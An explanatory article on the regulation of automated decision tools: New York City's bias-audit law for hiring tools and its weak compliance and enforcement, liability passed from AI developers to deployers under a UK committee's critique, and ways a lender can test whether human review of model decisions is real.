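Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools' outputs for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) places the duty to ensure an audit on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool.

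The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the New York law sets no minimum ratio.

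Few employers posted audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18, about 5%. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

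These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives the score and the interview 40% each can decide that the law does not apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Some employers stopped using such tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

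Many of the audits that did appear lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found that including the people with missing data could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants in their example had left the question about sex blank, and 10 of them had advanced. If those 10 were all men and the other 40 all women, the ratio would be (40/140) / (60/110), or 0.52. For tools that score people, the law requires auditors to compare how many in each group score above the median. Even if equal shares of men and women score above the median, an employer that interviews only the top 5% could interview almost no women.

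City officials did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

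The department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff will help the department review the audits that employers have posted. To find employers that should have posted an audit but didn't, the city would also need every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and to give the grounds for any exemption it claims.

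### Liability passed down to deployers

New York's law puts the duty on employers even when a vendor controls the tool. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises this kind of arrangement. The committee found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm. It also found that AI systems are opaque and that people often do not know that one has affected them. It said that many regulators deal with some of the harms but none coordinates the work, so some people who suffer harm will be unable to get redress.

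A contract can remove a developer's reason to fix a fault. Suppose the software firm's contract with the invented lender caps its liability at €20,000. A fault in the formula leads the lender to refuse 500 good borrowers, and it loses €600 on each, or €300,000 in total. Correcting the fault would cost the firm €50,000. The correction is worth making, but the firm saves €30,000 by leaving the fault in place and paying the lender €20,000. The refused applicants have no say because they are not parties to the contract.

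Some lawyers see less need for new legislation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that English law can generally deal with harms from AI (Freshfields, 2026). It expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence law covering cases where no contract does so, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. Even if courts can find someone liable, a refused applicant would first have to learn that a model was involved and then prove what went wrong, which are the difficulties that concern the committee.

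The committee wants an AI bill and a single regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists its other proposals, including approval before anyone supplies or uses a high-risk system, and due diligence duties for every organisation in the supply chain according to its role. The government's response was due by 14 November. In *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (Open Rights Group, 2026), published on 1 December, campaigners complained that no response had appeared.

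Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had already said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). In a September letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was considering every option. The committee has since listed liability and redress, independent verification of safety claims, and legal powers to access models among the gaps in UK regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

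### Whether human review is real

Organisations often answer worries about automated decisions by pointing to an employee who checks them. The human rights committee considers this insufficient, and its announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) states that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement.

The objection is sound where reviewers lack time, authority or information. A loan officer with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If only overruling the model requires a manager's signature, the officer has a reason to agree with it. An officer who sees only "35% chance of repayment" has nothing to check. Reviewers in these positions may also take the blame for a system that other people control.

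The lender can learn more about whether the officers' review is real by planting errors, since their 3% rate of overruling the model does not settle the question. It could put 50 closed applications with visible mistakes among the officers' ordinary files, for instance a payslip for €40,000 next to a recorded income of €4,000. If officers catch 45, the review works for mistakes of this kind, but if they catch only five, it is nominal, even if their job description requires it.

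A second experiment measures how much the model's recommendation affects officers' decisions. The lender takes 200 closed applications, attaches "approve" to a random half and "refuse" to the rest, and asks officers to decide them. Suppose they approve 88% of the first half and 12% of the second. The recommendation then shifts approvals by 76 percentage points, and the contents of the files have little effect. Some shift is reasonable when officers trust a good model, so the lender should look at the files where the documents clearly contradict the recommendation.

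The experiment with radiologists and mammograms showed that time and expertise do not guarantee a good result, so the lender should test its actual officers under their normal workload. It should also record why they agreed or disagreed with the model, and whether managers reversed or penalised their decisions to overrule it. It should count how many of the reviews that applicants requested produced new evidence, and how many refusals it reversed as a result of these reviews. If 100 applicants prove that a recorded debt was wrong and large enough to change the result, but reviewers reverse only two of the refusals, the reviewers probably lack the authority to do their job.

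A lender that fails these tests can give officers fewer files to review, access to the underlying documents, and the power to overrule the system without permission. Until the results improve, it should treat its decisions as solely automated and give applicants the legal protections that apply to such decisions.
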